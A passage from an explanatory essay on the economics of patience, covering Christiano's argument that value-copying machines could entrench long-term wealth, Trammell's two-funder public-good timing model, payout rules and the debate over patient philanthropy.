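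In the first model, which is deliberately naive, whoever controls some resources today also controls what they produce tomorrow. Those whose values mostly concern the future favour reinvesting everything, while others spend some of what they have. The spenders' share of resources shrinks until those with extremely patient values hold nearly everything. From then on, each value's share stays about the same as long as its holders remain patient.

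A patient value can quickly come to own almost all resources. Suppose it starts with 1% of them and reinvests everything, while the other values reinvest 80% of their holdings and earn the same return. Its holdings then grow by a quarter relative to theirs each period, so it owns just over half of all resources after 21 periods and more than 99% after 42.

Christiano says that the model is plainly wrong about the world so far, since long-term interests do not dominate the economy. He gives four reasons, all of which come down to the fact that people are the most important resource and nobody can own the next generation of them:

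- Children do not reliably share their parents' values, and people's own values change during their lives.
- Most of the world's income is wages. By his figures, someone with 1% of the capital receives only about 0.3% of world output.
- Governments tax large fortunes or confiscate them.
- Owners die and must leave their wealth to managers whose values differ a little from theirs.

He then argues that machine intelligence could remove each of these obstacles. Owners could choose the values of the machines that succeed them. If machines did nearly all the work, whoever owned 1% of the capital would also receive about 1% of the income from labour. Machines might gain political representation and use it to resist redistribution. A machine that shared its owner's values exactly could manage the owner's wealth indefinitely. Such machines might therefore fix the distribution of influence for a very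 long time. Christiano thinks this plausible but "very far from certain". He is describing what may happen, not what ought to happen.

The growth models support the first two steps. In Andolfatto and Redekop's economy, random changes in patience between generations stopped the most patient family from taking over, and exact copying of values would remove those changes. Wages protected Ada, who owns nothing in the sisters' steady state but still consumes a quarter of all output. If machines drove her wage to zero, she would end up with nothing even without borrowing.

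His answer on taxation is weaker. He reasons that if machines have equal representation and 1% of them share his values, he has no particular reason to expect politics to reduce that share. This assumes that votes are spread among values in the same proportions as wealth. Machines with patient values start with a small share of both, and the less patient majority could vote to tax them as they grow richer. The model works only if property stays secure throughout that period and nobody forces the patient to share, as the planner did when she returned to divide Bertha's savings.

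Christiano also considers losses that owners cannot control. If the lost resources disappear, they only lower everyone's growth rate. If they go to lucky strangers, he argues, then in a world of machines an investor can own a proportionate share of the strangers. This argument does not address differences in skill, and the most patient owner is sure to end up with the most only if all owners can invest equally well. An owner with logarithmic utility and no wage reinvests a fraction δ of her wealth, so her wealth grows by a factor of δR per period. If her discount factor δ is 0.9 and her return R is 1.2, it grows by 8%. The wealth of a less patient owner with a discount factor of 0.8 and a return of 1.4 grows by 12%.

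Finally, the model leaves out cases where one value's spending also benefits another, as when two funders support the same cause.

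## Two funders of the same cause

Saving is a different problem when people spend their savings on the same cause. Bertha gets nothing when Ada buys herself dinner, but if Ada pays to clean up the lake they both swim in, Bertha benefits as much as if she had paid for it herself. Economists call goods like the clean lake public goods. Anyone who wants to pay for one has to consider what the other funders will pay for, and when.

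In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studies two funders who discount the future at different rates. Each has a fixed budget for the cause and decides only when to spend it. Unspent money earns a return. Both care about total spending at each date, no matter whose money it is.

Trammell's main result has a precedent in research on funders who give only once. In 1986 Theodore Bergstrom and two co-authors showed that donors with only slightly different tastes usually end up funding almost entirely different projects. Suppose two donors like both a theatre and an orchestra, but one slightly prefers the theatre and the other the orchestra. As long as the first is paying for the theatre, the second does more good, by her own standards, by giving another pound to the orchestra. Trammell treats each date as a separate project, with the impatient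 funder leaning towards the early ones.

### Why the funders take turns

Suppose Ada and Bertha each have an account of 50 units for cleaning the lake. As with their inheritance, their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8, and unspent money grows by 30% per period (R = 1.3). Each gets utility ln(x) from total spending of x. Trammell works in continuous time and with a wider family of utility functions, so the sisters' figures are this report's calculations.

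The test for investing is the same as before: δR × u′(x₁) must be above u′(x₀). With logarithmic utility, a sister is therefore willing to spend in both of two successive periods only if

x₁ = δR × x₀

Ada therefore wants total spending to fall to 0.65 times its previous level each period, while Bertha wants it to grow by 4%. While Ada is paying, spending falls at her rate, and a unit that Bertha holds for another period is worth 0.8 × 1.3/0.65 = 1.6 times as much to her as a unit spent at once, so she invests everything. Once Bertha is paying, spending grows at her rate. A unit that Ada held for another period would then be worth only 0.5 × 1.3/1.04 = 0.625 times as much to her as a unit spent at once, so she should already have spent it.

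So Ada pays for everything until her money runs out, and Bertha pays for everything afterwards. They share the cost of at most one period, at the changeover.

In the first version of the game, each sister commits to a spending schedule at the start without seeing the other's. Ada spends 33.3 units in the first period and her remaining 21.7 in the second. By the third period Bertha's account has grown to 84.5 units. She spends a fifth of it, 16.9 units, and then 4% more in each later period. Neither sister would change her schedule given the other's.

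For funders who spend continuously and have logarithmic utility, the same reasoning gives the date of the changeover:

T = ln(1 + ρ₁B₁/ρ₂B₂) / ρ₁

where ρ₁ and B₁ are the impatient funder's discount rate and budget, and ρ₂ and B₂ are the patient funder's. If their rates are 5% and 0.5% a year and their budgets are equal, the patient funder waits 48 years. If he starts with only 1% of the money, he waits 138 years. Trammell's own rough estimate, for a perfectly patient funder and an equally rich partner with ordinary impatience, is about fifty years.

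Even a small difference in patience fully determines which funder pays when. At discount rates of 5% and 4.9%, the impatient funder pays for everything for the first 14 years. If the rates were identical, the funders could divide the costs in countless ways, because both would care only about total spending. Trammell therefore calls the usual assumption of a common discount rate "knife-edge".

### The first-mover advantage

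Now suppose Ada commits to a schedule first and Bertha then responds. In the first version, Ada paid for the second period because Bertha's schedule left it unfunded. If Bertha can respond, she will fund it herself, since she cares about the second period almost as much as the first. Ada can therefore spend all 50 units at once and let Bertha start paying a period earlier.

| Total spending | Both commit at once | Ada commits first | A joint plan |
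|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 33.3 (Ada) | 50.0 (Ada) | 32.0 |
| Second period | 21.7 (Ada) | 13.0 (Bertha) | 25.5 |
| Third period | 16.9 (Bertha) | 13.5 (Bertha) | 21.4 |
| Fourth period | 17.6 (Bertha) | 14.1 (Bertha) | 19.0 |

Ada is better off than if they had committed at the same time, by as much as if spending were 2% higher in every period. Bertha is worse off, by as much as if spending were 13% lower. She could try announcing that she will pay nothing before the third period, whatever Ada does. But if Ada had already emptied her account, carrying out the threat would leave the lake filthy for a period, which would hurt Bertha because she also swims in it.

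In the version Trammell considers most important, neither funder commits, and each can adjust at every moment to what both have spent so far. The impatient funder still has an advantage much like that of moving first. Once Ada has spent her money, Bertha has to plan around Ada's empty account, so the advantage doesn't depend on anyone believing an announcement from Ada. The spending in the middle column is also an equilibrium for the sisters when neither can commit.

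### Why both could do better

When at least one funder commits, Trammell finds a single equilibrium, and it is inefficient because each funder ignores how the timing of her spending affects the other. In the first column, Ada has chosen her two amounts so that moving a little money between them makes almost no difference to her, but Bertha would like Ada to spend more in the second period. Similarly, moving a little of Bertha's later spending earlier would make almost no difference to Bertha, but Ada would prefer it.

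They could trade. Suppose Ada spends 1 unit less in the first period so that she can spend 1.3 more in the second, while Bertha spends 1.7 more in the third period and 2.2 less in the fourth. Each sister loses slightly from her own change but gains more from the other's.

The waste is larger when Ada goes first. Both sisters would prefer the joint plan in the last column, the kind of committed plan they could have adopted for their inheritance. Switching to it from the middle column would be as good as raising spending in every period by 3% for Ada and by 14% for Bertha.

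When both funders adjust continuously, there are many equilibria, and some of them are efficient. The funders can hold each other to a plan by threatening to return to their selfish schedules. Economists already knew that such threats can support efficient contributions in continuous time if everyone can see what everyone else gives, because a funder who cheats gains for only an instant before the others react. Two separate funders can therefore carry out an efficient weighted utilitarian plan without a planner. Trammell contrasts this with Millner and Heal's planner, who wastes resources by replanning with fixed weights.

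However, a funder needs money to make such a threat. If Ada paid for most of the first two periods of the joint plan and ran out, nothing would stop Bertha from slowing down to the pace she prefers. The efficient equilibria presumably require both funders to keep some money unspent for a long time, which is hard for the impatient one.

The funders also have to settle on one of these many equilibria, and their difference in patience may help. In the coordination game that Agranov and colleagues ran, even a small difference in patience made failures to coordinate significantly less common, because players could use it to work out who should get the better payoff first.

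A patient funder could also pay the impatient one to wait. In the model in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020), a patient funder can subsidise a partner's later spending. To get Ada to spend at the pace Bertha wants, a subsidy would have to make each unit she carried over buy 60% more than it otherwise would, and do so again in each further period. Subsidies this large are expensive, so the patient funder often does best to invest everything until he can afford to subsidise enough to produce his preferred schedule.

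### What waiting is worth to a small funder

In Trammell's model, a patient funder with little money gains more from waiting, relative to what she has, than a rich one does, which gives her a reason not to simply follow the others. Suppose the sisters have 100 units between them and commit at the same time. The last column below compares the discounted utility Bertha gets from her account if she waits with what she gets if she spends it at Ada's pace.

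| Bertha's account | Periods that Ada funds alone | Value of waiting relative to spending at Ada's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2.3 times |
| 10 | 5 | 7 times |
| 1 | 8 | 32 times |

Each period that Ada pays for makes Bertha's money 1.6 times as valuable to Bertha. The less Bertha has, the longer Ada's spending takes to fall to a level that Bertha can improve on, so the gain compounds for longer. Trammell proves that this gain has no upper limit. As the patient funder's share of the money shrinks towards zero, the funder would give up almost the whole budget to be free to spend the rest on their own schedule. An unusually impatient funder with a small budget gains nothing comparable.

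These multiples are so large partly because Ada's spending halves in present value every period and nobody replaces her. With logarithmic utility, a cause that has almost no money is in a disastrous state, so Bertha's later spending is extremely valuable. Real causes, however, attract new donors. A small funder who expects others' total spending to grow by a factor of g each period should wait only if δR is above g. If other people's spending on the lake grew by 4% or more per period, Bertha would have no reason to wait.

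### Minimum-spending rules

American law limits how long a foundation can wait. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*, private foundations have faced strict federal rules since 1969, including one that makes them distribute 5% of their assets each year. Donors can avoid this rule with a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that lets them put money in now and recommend grants later. These accounts held almost $150 billion in 2020. In 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill that would have imposed payout requirements on the accounts too.

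Critics see the growing balances as money withheld from charity. Trammell points out that patient donors would also let their balances grow if they thought everyone else was spending too fast.

Suppose a law made Bertha spend a fifth of her account in every period. This would hurt her, even though a fifth is the share she would choose if she were the only funder. She would be paying during the periods that Ada would otherwise have covered, and Ada would respond by stretching her own money over four periods instead of two. If each sister starts with 50 units, the law is as bad for Bertha as a 12% cut in spending in every period, and as good for Ada as a 14% increase. It also lowers the value of Bertha's account to her, by 8% if she has 50 units, by a third if she has 10 and by more than half if she has only 1. The smallest patient funder loses the largest share because nearly all the value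 of her money comes from spending it late.

A 5% payout rule can force a patient donor to spend faster than she should, even when there are no other funders. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* suggests that a philanthropist should probably not give future people less moral weight, but should still discount for the risks of extinction, expropriation and drift in the fund's values, and for changes in the opportunities to do good. With logarithmic utility, a sole funder with a discount rate of 1% a year should spend 1% of the fund each year. If the value of extra spending falls faster, with utility of −1/x from spending x, then at the same discount rate and a 5% return on investments she should spend 3%.

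### The debate over patient philanthropy

Trammell thinks many donors should act on this reasoning, and some should invest for longer than a lifetime. He made the case in a podcast by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…*. American shares have returned over 7% a year on average for the past century, he says, and at 7% a fund grows almost 870-fold in a hundred years. Future trustees will probably also know more about how to help, just as donors today can pay for malaria nets, which were not an option two centuries ago.

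He uses land to illustrate the price of the distant future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land, so someone who buys the land and leases it out for a century pays about 10% of its price for the right to use it after that. If the same ratio held for the following century, the right to use the land from 200 years onward would cost 1% of its price. Most people don't want to wait, so they sell rights to the distant future cheaply to anyone who is willing to.

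The argument requires that people really are impatient, meaning that they care less about later welfare simply because it is later, or that they care less about their descendants than about themselves. Trammell writes in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* that the argument is most likely to fail on this assumption. Some economists think that what looks like impatience is mostly a response to uncertainty about future payoffs. If so, a high return would reward investors for bearing risk, and a patient donor would face the same risk as everyone else.

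In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) objects that a donor could give the money to poor people now and let them invest it in the same shares. If they would rather spend it on food or medicine, spending it probably helps them more. Trammell answers that a donor should do what is best for people and their descendants together, which means being more patient than those people would like. Bouchard considers it paternalistic to withhold money from people because they would spend it. They disagree about whether the living have the right to decide for their descendants, which a calculation of returns can't settle. The same problem arose with the avaricious citizens in Millner and Heal's oil-rich country.

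Investing also achieves little if helping people becomes more expensive as fast as the fund grows. Bouchard imagines a donor with $10 billion. Giving it away today would save at least 1.8 million lives, at no more than $5,500 each. Investing it at 7% a year for a century would turn it into $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries had by then become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the fund would save fewer than 1.2 million.

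In a comment on Bouchard's post, Trammell replied that his argument can hold even if returns are sometimes below the rate of growth, or if giving now is sometimes better than waiting exactly a hundred years. It requires only that some later date is probably better than today, until patient donors control a large share of the funding. This is a fair answer to the example, because if the cost of saving a life then rose by only 2% a year and the fund continued to earn 7%, waiting would become better than giving today within another ten years. But the answer makes the argument hard to test, since showing that one date is worse than today doesn't rule out the others. The answer also assumes that returns will stay well above growth long after the poorest countries have caught up.

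A fund that waits this long may not survive. Trammell accepts that there may be a significant risk of expropriation every year. If that risk is 1%, a fund has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but at 7% growth its expected value still rises more than 300-fold. This calculation assumes the risk stays constant. Bouchard objects that governments would almost certainly outlaw such funds once they became rich and powerful, so the risk would be greatest just when the patient funder was ready to spend. Trammell thinks that a fund for raising human consumption in general might have to grow for around a thousand years, until it owned a large fraction of the world's wealth. He admits that it would probably never get there, but thinks the attempt could still do the most good on average. That conclusion depends on a small chance of an enormous fund, which would disappear if governments taxed or seized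 large fortunes.

The fund's managers may also stop serving its purpose. *The Quick Spending and the Dead* (2021) compares foundations before and after their donors die. Because the timing of a death is fairly random, the comparison is a natural test of how managers behave once the donor is no longer watching. Changes in overheads and payouts suggest that managers start to run the foundation for their own comfort and security. Critics of patient giving add that few old charitable funds have survived. Trammell has replied that many of them may never have been meant to last forever, but this does not address foundations that survive and neglect their purpose.

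The article on donors' deaths recommends keeping or raising mandatory payouts, the rules that harm Bertha so much in the model. Bertha manages her own account and never changes her mind, but a donor who must rely on successors should include the yearly chance of losing the fund to them in her discount rate. If that chance and the other risks came to 5% a year, a sole funder with logarithmic utility would spend 5% a year anyway, so the American payout rule would not change her spending.
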